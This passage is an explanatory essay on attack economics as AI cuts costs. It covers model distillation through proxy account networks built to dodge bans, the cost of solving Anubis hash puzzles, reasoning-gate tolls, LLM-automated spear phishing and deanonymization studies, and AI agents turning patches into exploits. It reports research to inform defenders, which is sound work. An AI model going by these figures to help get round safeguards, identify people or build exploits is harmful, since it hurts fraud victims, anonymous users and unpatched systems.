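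Banning accounts one at a time didn't work well either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The accounts came from proxy services, businesses that resell access to AI models in places where the developers don't offer it. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and made the copying harder to spot by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests.

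If the letter counted all of Alibaba's traffic up to June 5, at least 122 million exchanges came after that date. That would be over two million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. But Anthropic may since have found earlier traffic that the letter missed, in which case the copying sped up less than these figures suggest.

Anthropic's current defenses change the other terms in the formula. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization and ban them together, and it has trained classifiers to recognize requests designed to copy its models. Both measures shorten the time an account can be used. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so each stolen answer is worth less as training material. Owners of accounts that show signs of abuse may have to prove their identity, which makes an account cost more.

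These measures have had some effect. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Protecting one model well may therefore shift the copying to another model.

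The figures are Anthropic's own, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, but the answer wouldn't change the number of accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* says Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns in February.

### Anubis and the hash puzzle

Public websites often have no accounts to limit, and limits per network address have the same weakness. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, estimates that bots make about seven million requests a day to the site. In reply, other users blamed networks that relay traffic through home computers and televisions. If the requests came from a million homes, each address would send seven a day, fewer than many honest visitors make.

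Kernel.org therefore uses Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the page loads. The puzzle uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The output looks random, and the only known way to get a particular kind of output is to try many inputs.

As *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* explains, the server sends the browser a challenge. The browser adds a number to it, computes the hash, and tries other numbers until the hash starts with enough zeros. The server needs to compute only one hash to check the answer. It then gives the browser a signed cookie, a small file the browser sends with each later request.

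Each digit has a one in 16 chance of being zero, so a puzzle that requires d zeros takes 16^d hashes on average. The default is four zeros. Adding one more makes the search 16 times as long.

| Zeros required | Average number of hashes | Small cloud server | iPhone 17 | Cheap phone | Cost to a crawler per million puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 8 cents |
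| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds | 42 seconds | $1.35 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 8 seconds | 168 seconds | 11 minutes | $22 |

The server times are based on about 2.1 million hashes a second, which the security researcher Tavis Ormandy measured on a free Google cloud machine. The iPhone times are based on 100,000 a second in the browser, reported by a user called semiquaver, who waited about 180 seconds for a six-zero puzzle. The cheap phone is assumed to run at a quarter of that speed, and the costs are based on renting the cloud machine for $7 a month.

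In August 2025, Ormandy, in *Anubis*, estimated what the default setting costs a crawler that keeps its cookies. By default, a cookie lasts seven days, so the crawler has to solve one puzzle per site per week. Ormandy took the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in for the number of websites using it:

11,508 × 65,536 / 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds

Six minutes on a free machine would therefore pay for a week's access to all of them, at a cost of "approximately $0".

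Xe Iaso, who created Anubis, largely accepts this. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Iaso said that Anubis is "mostly doing rate limiting" and that any barrier makes low-effort scrapers give up. Most of them don't run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, so they can't start the puzzle. Some run a full browser but don't save cookies, so they have to solve a new puzzle for every page.

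*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (June 2026) supports the first part of this reply. It reports a test in which Anubis blocked simple scrapers that fetch pages without running the pages' code. Anubis probably also blocked them partly because they sent default names that identified them as programs. Either way, the scrapers failed because they lacked a browser, not because of the computation that hashing requires.

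The second part of the reply is true, but the sum involved is small. If each of the seven million daily bot requests to kernel.org required solving a five-zero puzzle, the total cost would be about $9.50 a day.

The site's experience fits these numbers. Ryabitsev-Prime reports that bots there now solve five-zero puzzles, and that with six zeros the site is usable only by "extremely patient people". One laptop owner replied that the puzzle had once taken more than three minutes. Anubis and some analysis of the requests together remove about 45% of all requests, a useful reduction, but a third of the site's computing capacity still goes to scrapers.

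### A toll that honest users can't pay

Laurie and Clayton's 2004 paper, *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, explains why making the puzzles harder fails. They asked how long an email puzzle would have to take to stop spam.

They started with the spammer's budget. A computer cost about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, and a spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email and might do so again, so the machine would pay its way by sending 2,000 emails a day. To keep it below that, each puzzle has to take

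86,400 seconds / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

An honest user's computer sent an average of about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it seemed to have room to send 33 times as many. But spammers would buy fast machines while other people used what they had. The best machines solved even the fairest puzzles then available four times as fast as the worst machines did, which cut the margin from 33 times to eight.

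Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for them. Keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each of a million hijacked machines to 250 messages a day. Each message would then need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve, and honest senders could send only about four times as many messages as they do on average.

Many honest senders would exceed these limits. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the daily limits would have stopped only 0.6% to 1.6% of them. But people tend to switch on a computer and send several emails at once, while a spammer's machine runs all night. Measured by the hour, the limits would have affected 5% to 13% of honest senders. Laurie and Clayton concluded that such limits would work only if there were a gap of "many orders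 of magnitude" between what honest users and abusers can do.

Hashing puzzles take longer to solve on a visitor's phone than on a crawler's server. The cloud server in the table hashes 21 times as fast as the iPhone and 84 times as fast as the cheap phone. Suppose a website wants crawling to cost $100 per million pages, or a hundredth of a cent per page. At the assumed rental price, each puzzle would have to take about 78 million hashes. An iPhone 17 would need 13 minutes to solve one, and the cheap phone would need 52.

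Those are averages, and the search depends on luck. About one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of hashes, which would take over two and a half hours on the cheap phone. Visitors who give up before the search finishes don't get the week-long cookie.

Iaso has to look for a setting that annoys scrapers without driving people away, and described hating the search. One adjustment, meant to keep phones from overheating, locked out some Pixel 8 Pro owners. Anubis uses only half of a processor's cores, and that phone has nine, so its browser worked with four and a half and sometimes sent a fractional answer, which the server rejected.

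Cheaper AI inference does not reduce what a crawler spends on solving a website's puzzles, because the puzzles require hashing. Faster processors do make hashing cheaper, but the website can then raise the difficulty, which works as long as visitors' phones improve at the same rate.

The expiry formula therefore gives no date for Anubis. If a page is worth a hundredth of a cent to a crawler, the margin of a five-zero puzzle is already about 0.013. The puzzle fails because crawlers can rent machines that hash far faster than legitimate visitors' phones.

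### Charging in tokens

Websites could instead require work from an agent's language model. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, argue that hash puzzles are too easy for anyone with graphics processors or a network of hijacked machines, and that fake accounts can overwhelm rate limits. They propose giving agents word puzzles that require general knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so that the model has to generate many tokens. The website prepares the puzzles in advance and checks each answer against a stored one. For the strongest models tested, solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as creating them.

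On a test website, people struggled with the puzzles for 11 minutes and only partly solved them, while a browsing agent solved them all in two to five minutes. The puzzles are therefore a poor choice for pages that people visit. They are better suited to services meant only for agents, such as a server that supplies data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. In that setting, an agent got access within 17 seconds.

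Unlike Anubis, this toll gets weaker as inference gets cheaper. If a puzzle costs an agent one cent today and prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, it will cost between 0.01 and 0.04 cents in two years. Creating puzzles gets cheaper too, so the 9.2-fold ratio may hold, but abusers respond to the amount they pay rather than the ratio. To keep the toll at one cent, the operator would have to require 25 to 100 times as many tokens per visit, including from honest agents.

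## Fraud and loss of anonymity once limited by human effort

Few people have ever been targeted by a criminal who spent an afternoon studying them, because defrauding most people would not earn enough to justify the time. People who post online under a made-up name leave clues to their identity, but following those clues used to take an investigator hours. Nobody designed this protection. It existed because such work was expensive, mostly due to the human labor involved.

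*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) describes how criminals had to choose between researching one rich target closely and sending the same crude message to millions of people. They could almost never do both, so the average person only had to recognize the crude message.

### What a victim has to be worth

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, expressed this protection as an inequality. Suppose that a fraction d of the population is "viable", meaning that attacking one of them brings a net gain of G. Everyone else yields nothing, and each attack on them wastes its cost, C. Attacking everybody is profitable if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

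d > C / (G + C)

An attack costs C and yields a net gain of G from a viable victim, so the attacker takes G + C from that victim before costs. If 1% of people are viable, G must be 99 times C for the attacker to break even.

An attacker can also be selective. Herley gives each person a score, x, that sums up what the attacker can see, such as a job or an address. Attacking that person makes sense only if

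P(viable | x) × G > P(not viable | x) × C

Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains why scammers use a far-fetched story. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but everyone who replies needs a long correspondence. A far-fetched story puts off all but the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who will back out later. If a model can handle the correspondence for a few cents, the scammer loses very little on people who back out and can use a believable story.

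### From dollars to cents

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured the cost of targeting one person with a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into clicking a harmful link. Researching someone and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, which comes to $19.58 at the average US wage or $3.10 at the average Russian wage. AI software did the same work for about four cents. Sending the email added another cent, because spam filters block overused web domains and phishers have to keep buying new ones.

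Heiding and colleagues used an industry estimate that one successful fraud brings in $136. By Herley's inequality, an attacker paying US wages then profits from attacking everyone by hand only if at least 14% of people are viable targets. At Russian wages the threshold is 2.3%, and with the software it is one person in 2,700.

If one person in 1,000 is a viable victim, finding one by hand at Russian wages costs $3,100, so the margin is about 23. With the software, it costs $50, and the margin is 0.37.

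The next table applies Herley's model to a selective attacker and a million people, 1,000 of them viable. The attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each, which is the lowest of the three skill levels Herley modeled. The attacker starts with the best prospects and stops when the next person's expected yield no longer covers the cost of attacking them.

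| Cost per target | People worth targeting | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.58 (by hand, US wage) | 120 | 27 | $1,300 |
| $3.10 (by hand, Russian wage) | 4,300 | 200 | $14,000 |
| $0.05 (software) | 362,000 | 930 | $108,000 |

When the cost falls from $3.10 to five cents, 84 times as many people become worth targeting. The number of victims rises less than fivefold, because most of the people added are unlikely to fall for an attack. The chance that someone in this population receives a personally researched attack rises from 0.4% to 36%.

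Real attackers don't know how many people are viable. Herley saw this as a further protection, because attackers need many examples of victims to learn to recognize good prospects, but can't find those victims profitably until they can recognize good prospects. When attempts are cheap enough, attackers can profitably collect these examples without selecting their targets. If one person in 1,000 is viable, finding the first hundred victims this way costs $310,000 by hand at Russian wages but $5,000 with the software, which is less than the $13,600 those victims would yield.

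### Phishing emails by experts and by models

Heiding and colleagues tested their software on 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". They randomly split the volunteers into four groups of about 25 and counted how many people in each group clicked a link.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, toned down to get past spam filters | 12% |
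| Human experts | One email written for the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, with no human help | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | The same, with corrections where needed | 56% |

The software searched the web for each person, built a profile, and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Having a human check and correct the emails took up to a few minutes each and made no clear difference to how many recipients clicked.

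With groups this small, 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, so the true rates for experts and AI could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The cost comparison is also uneven, because it counts 30 minutes of work for every expert email even though the experts sent all their volunteers the same invitation to join a research project. Half an hour spread over 25 people is 72 seconds each, or about 11 cents at the Russian wage, so human effort was never much of a barrier for groups with a shared interest. The researchers reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, which is probably right.

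To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues also needed to know how often a click leads to money. They found no reliable figure for fraud, so they used the median from legitimate marketing, 2.35%. Combined with the 54% click rate, this means about 1.3% of targets would yield money, which is too few for attacks by hand to be profitable at Russian wages but far more than automated attacks require. The researchers estimated that developing the software would cost $16,120, which an attacker would recover after about 10,000 emails. If only 0.6% of clicks led to money, it would take about 54,000 emails.

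These results are dated, since the emails went out in late 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote them, is now several generations old. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, so it is not newer evidence.

The main later experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), was much larger, testing 7,700 people. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), they were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, and the software started with only their email addresses. Phishing Tackle, a company that sells security training, reports that personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each.

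That advantage is smaller than the 4.5-fold difference between AI and ordinary spam in 2024, but the evidence is better because the sample is much larger. It is also enough to make personalizing worthwhile. At $136 per fraud and a 2.35% chance that a click leads to money, a click is worth about $3.20. Spending three cents to triple the clicks pays off if even one person in 200 would have clicked on the generic email.

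In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 working Americans rate emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs, using four levels of personal detail. Each extra level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, so an attacker needs accurate information as well as good writing. The participants knew that every email was fake, and what people say they would do can differ from what they do with a full inbox.

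Models can also help people spot these emails. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The two relevant measures are recall, the share of people the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. A system that guesses only when it is confident has high precision but lower recall.

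In the first set of tests, an AI agent with web search received a description of a person based on what that person had written. For three of the four groups, the researchers used accounts whose owners were already known and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The fourth group was scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

| Group | People | Recall | Precision |
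|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing their careers | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 27% | 82% |

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Dividing by recall gives a cost per success of $1.50 to $6 for the Hacker News users and $4 to $16 for the Reddit users discussing their careers. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours, and three hours at the average US wage cost over $100.

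The Hacker News result is probably higher than it would be for typical anonymous accounts, because the users tested had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and presumably weren't trying to hide. The scientists are a more realistic case, since someone had already tried to conceal their identities. But the researchers had no answer key for them, so they had to judge by hand whether each match was right.

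The second set of tests matched profiles between two collections without a web search. Models summarized each person's posts, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and a stronger model picked a match from it or gave no answer. The researchers compared this with an older statistical method known for matching anonymized Netflix film ratings to public reviews.

Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the models matched 45.1% of the people at 99% precision, while the older method matched 0.1%. At the same precision, they also matched about a third of 5,000 Reddit users to posts the same users wrote at least a year later. When the models had only film reviews from different Reddit communities, the share of users they matched fell to 2.8%. People who had written more were much easier to identify. At 90% precision, the models identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned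 one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The researchers also estimate that recall would be at least 9%, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find. This claim is weak because the system would have to falsely match no more than about one in a million people who have no true match, and the test included only 5,000 such people.

Using an agent to identify the person behind an account costs a few dollars, still much more than writing a phishing email. Trying it on a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million, so most criminals would target only people they had a reason to identify. The cost no longer protects anyone whose name is worth about $20 to somebody, such as a whistleblower's employer, a stalker or a government looking for its critics. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, an attempt will cost 10 to 80 cents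 one year after the study.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit automated access and bulk downloads of users' posts. They doubt that AI companies could detect when their models are being used to identify anonymous users, because summarizing, searching and ranking all look harmless.

### Finding what is valuable in stolen data

Human effort also limits thieves who copy a computer's files. Most of the files are worthless to them, and reading them all to find the valuable ones takes too long. This is one reason so many criminals use ransomware, which locks all of a victim's files and demands the same kind of payment from everyone.

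Carlini and colleagues measured how well models can sort such data, using half a million long-public emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its results were wrong. A model found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

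Models can also find secrets that have no fixed format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. No email had to mention the affair, because the model could compare how he wrote to different people. It was the only model tested that found the affair reliably, and running it on all 150 employees' emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

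If the total was $3,000, that is $20 per person. If prices fall five- to tenfold each year, by late 2026, a year and a half later, the same work would cost between 60 cents and $1.80 per person. Most mailboxes contain nothing as damaging, so the cost per usable secret is much higher. Searching pictures was even more expensive. A model that checked a million random images from the web at about one cent each found 12 with real financial information, or one for every $830 spent.

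### Practical obscurity

American law uses the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy that comes from records being hard to gather. The term dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for its criminal records on four brothers named Medico. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the file of Charles, the only one still alive. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, explains that the court sided with the FBI because the information was "practically obscure", even though it was available elsewhere.

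Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, defines practical obscurity as the idea that details in court records can be so hard to find that people have a privacy interest in keeping the collected details from the public, even if each detail is public on its own.

The ruling lets the government withhold a file it has compiled, but it doesn't stop anyone else from compiling the same file. In 1989 that meant visiting courthouses and police stations, and it still does for records that exist only on paper. Records scanned and put online used to stay somewhat obscure because software read old scans badly. In March 2025 the US government released 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy. Carlini and colleagues report that conventional tools found 142 social security numbers in them, while a model found 708, some of them handwritten.

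Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for anonymous accounts. Their results support this for people who post a lot. But someone who has mentioned only one film has a 3.1% chance of being identified, so they still have considerable obscurity, at least until the models improve.

### Getting the money out

A common objection is that criminals are limited by the difficulty of turning a successful deception into money they can keep, not by a shortage of things to write. Herley himself notes that "few programs output cash". Thieves may steal millions of passwords, but to empty the bank accounts they have to recruit and manage money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. The attack fails if the bank can reverse the transfer.

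How much this protects people depends on what kind of limit it is. Suppose that cashing out costs K per victim and that the takings are R. The attacker pays K only when a fraud succeeds, so attacking everybody is profitable if

d × (R − K) > C

If mules take half of the $136, the share of viable people that the software needs rises from one in 2,700 to one in 1,400, so even expensive mules do little to restore the old protection. A limit on the number of victims would do much more. If a gang has only enough mules for 200 victims a month, finding 930 doesn't increase its income much, although it can choose the 200 with the most money.

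Loss figures give the objection some support. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $20.877 billion in losses in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Of more than a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI. These accounted for $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses, two years or more after models had made persuasive writing easy to produce. Total complaints rose 17% from 2024, according to figures in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). The rise would probably have been steeper if writing had been the main limit on fraud.

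Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote to them, and the FBI accepts that its AI figures may be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so they are not separate evidence that AI's share is larger.

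The objection is weakest for investment fraud, the costliest type, with $8.6 billion in reported losses. Victims send the money themselves, usually in cryptocurrency, which no bank can call back. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes many of these frauds as long-term cons. They take weeks or months of friendly conversation, which models make cheaper. Across all types of crime, more than $11 billion of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency, so cashing out may already have been fairly easy for over half of the money.

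Criminals still prefer targets who are likely to pay, however. ASIS International also reports more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams, in which fraudsters offer to get back money the victim has lost to someone else. Losses totaled about $1.4 billion, or $133,000 per complaint. People who have paid once are more likely to pay again, as Herley suggested in 2012, so their names are valuable even if it becomes easy to write to everyone else.

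The FBI has not yet published its totals for 2026, and the individual cases are mixed. The need for large bank transfers did not prevent the alleged $129 million impersonation fraud, but in the New York case, the deception worked and the bank's back office then stopped the payment.

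## The time allowed for installing security updates

Many criminals break in through a flaw in the victim's software, often one the maker has already fixed in an update the victim hasn't installed. Security rules give organizations days or weeks to install updates, which is safe only if attackers need at least that long to turn a flaw into an attack.

Typically, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker writes a fix and releases it as an update, or patch. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog.

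The release also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one to see which lines changed and so where the flaw was. An attacker can then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and try it on everyone who hasn't updated. The margin is the time from the release of the fix to the first attack, divided by the time users take to install the fix. If attackers need 30 days and a company needs 14, the margin is about 2.1.

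### Deadlines before and after 2026

Researchers who report a software flaw usually set a date for publishing the details, so that the maker can't ignore the report. *90+30 policy* set out the rule that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, had followed since 2021. The maker had 90 days to release a fix, and Project Zero then withheld the details for another 30 days while users installed it. If the maker released the fix on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77.

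Those 30 days made sense only if attackers couldn't learn much from the fix. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on November 13 that Project Zero had dropped the 30 days because AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. That period drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

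For now, the change helps some users and hurts others. If a maker releases a fix on day 47, users get 43 days to install it before the details come out, instead of 30. If the fix comes on day 83, they get only seven days. Silvanovich explains that Project Zero is shortening the period gradually because makers warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws and that some makers might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet.

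Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company says the 90-day period assumed that people wrote the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Models now help with the fixes, and if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

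Anthropic will still wait after a patch before it shares full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45. Project Zero considers such a wait pointless and says it can give users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero is probably right about attackers who have a strong model and know how to use it, though the wait may slow less capable attackers.

Other deadlines apply to the organizations that install the fixes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets them for US federal civilian agencies. According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, agencies previously had 15 days for flaws in systems reachable from the internet and about two weeks for anything in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on June 10, replaced both rules. It gives four questions for deciding how urgent a flaw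 is:

- Can anyone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker get total control or only partial control?

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that if a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in. CISA names attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

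| Rule | Earlier limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero publishes details | 30 days after a fix, or 90 days after the report if there is none | 90 days after the report, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic publishes serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| US agencies fix the most urgent flaws | About two weeks | 3 days, binding from December 7, 2026 |
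| Microsoft's regular Windows update | Monthly | Monthly |

Microsoft still releases security updates monthly, so a fix that just misses one release can wait up to five weeks for the next. The updates now fix many more flaws than before. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) reports 570 fixes in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 1,400 in October.

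### How soon attacks begin

The most widely quoted figures come from Zero Day Clock, a website that measures the time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack. According to its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, the site takes publication dates from a US government database and dates of first exploitation from catalogs kept by CISA and the security company VulnCheck. It includes only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5% of the total, and groups them by the year in their CVE numbers.

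Google's separate series counts from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for 2018, 2024 and 2025, and *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) gives those for the years in between.

| Year | Zero Day Clock, median days | Google, mean days |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 63 |
| 2020 | 231 | 44 |
| 2022 | 68 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 5 |
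| 2024 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2025 | 0 | −7 |

Both series fall steeply, but Zero Day Clock exaggerates the fall at both ends. Some early delays are too long because CISA's catalog opened only in November 2021. If attackers used a flaw within a week of its publication in mid-2018, but the catalog provides the only date, the delay is recorded as more than three years. Zero Day Clock fills in some of the missing dates from a collection of published exploits. The recent medians are too low because the data can't yet include, for example, a flaw published in 2025 that attackers first use in 2028.

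The figure for 2026 is especially unstable. In May it was based on only 44 flaws. The headline average for the year was 20 hours in April and 6 hours in late June, according to the newsletter post *authorized speed*. Gerlach (2026) reports in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* that it was minus 23 hours by August.

A researcher for the competing database VulnDB describes another problem in a blog post also titled *Zero Day Clock* (2026). A flaw's CVE entry may appear long after the flaw became public, so an attack between those two dates looks like a zero-day, an attack on an undisclosed flaw. Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, and VulnDB counted 89.

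Google's negative averages are also easy to misread. They show that attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists, but not how long users have to install a patch before attacks begin. Suppose that attackers first exploit one flaw in five 60 days before its patch and the rest six days after. The mean is about −7 days, although for most of the flaws users had six days to install the patch.

AI can't explain most of the decline, because Google's average had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, when models could do little of this work. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

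VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows a much gentler trend, even though Zero Day Clock uses some of VulnCheck's data. VulnCheck groups flaws by when someone first saw an attack, so an old flaw that attackers have just started using counts toward the current year. The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

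This grouping is also biased. The number of published flaws rose 45% in half a year, so more of the flaws available to attackers are new, which alone would lower the median. Attacks are probably coming sooner, but by much less than Zero Day Clock's figures suggest.

### What an exploit costs to build with AI

These series record what attackers did. Other researchers have tested what a model could do with a flaw that is already public.

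*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-Genie, a group of AI agents that use a flaw's public description to rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and check that it works. CVE-Genie succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The check was important because some models produced fake exploits. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, often produced exploits that were wrong or attacked only a mock-up.

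*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reached the more skeptical conclusion that the agents it tested weren't ready for practical use. It tried the three best of 20 agents on 80 flaws in web software. The agents did well on simple code libraries but consistently failed on services with several components and a login.

The closest test of the grace period is *Patch-to-PoC*, from February 2026. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the fix for each of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. Google had rewarded people for demonstrating real exploits of all 100 flaws. The agent could read the code and experiment on a virtual computer, but it couldn't search the internet.

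OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the flaws on the first run and 64 after repeated runs. Attempts, including failed ones, took 19 minutes and cost $4.02 on average. Dividing by the success rate gives about 35 minutes and $7.18 per success. The same attempts with a smaller reasoning budget and a related model took longer, cost more and succeeded less often.

Success here meant crashing the kernel through the flaw. An attacker who wants to take over the machine has to do more. *FORGE* (2026), a study from June, graded agents by how far they got. They at least triggered the flaw in 409 of 603 cases (68%), at about $1.50 per case, but fully took over only 33 of the test applications. Dividing the cost of all 603 cases by those 33 gives about $27 per full takeover. The agents had an easier target than a real attacker would, because other agents had written the test applications to contain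 the flaw.

| Study | Flaws tried | Success means | Share that succeeded | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, 2025 | 841 | Exploit passes an automated check | 51% | $5.44 |
| Pu and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | Flaw crashes the kernel | 56% | $7.18 |
| *FORGE*, 2026 | 603 | Flaw triggered or better | 68% | $2.21 |
| *FORGE*, 2026 | 603 | Full takeover | 5% | $27 |

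Even if turning a crash into a reliable attack costs a hundred times as much as finding the crash, the total is about $700. It may cost far less. Gerlach mentions that the researcher Sean Heelan spent $50 to get more than 40 working exploits for a single flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* adds that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned a CVE entry into a working exploit in hours, under controlled conditions.

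### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. Its code is often public, and someone who finds a flaw can sometimes take the money directly, so the cost of an attack can be compared with what it earns. In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had robbed since 2020 and had ten AI models attack copies of them in a simulator.

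The models broke into 207 of the contracts, with up to eight tries each. The models may have seen some of the attacks in training, so the researchers also looked at contracts robbed after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke into 56% of those.

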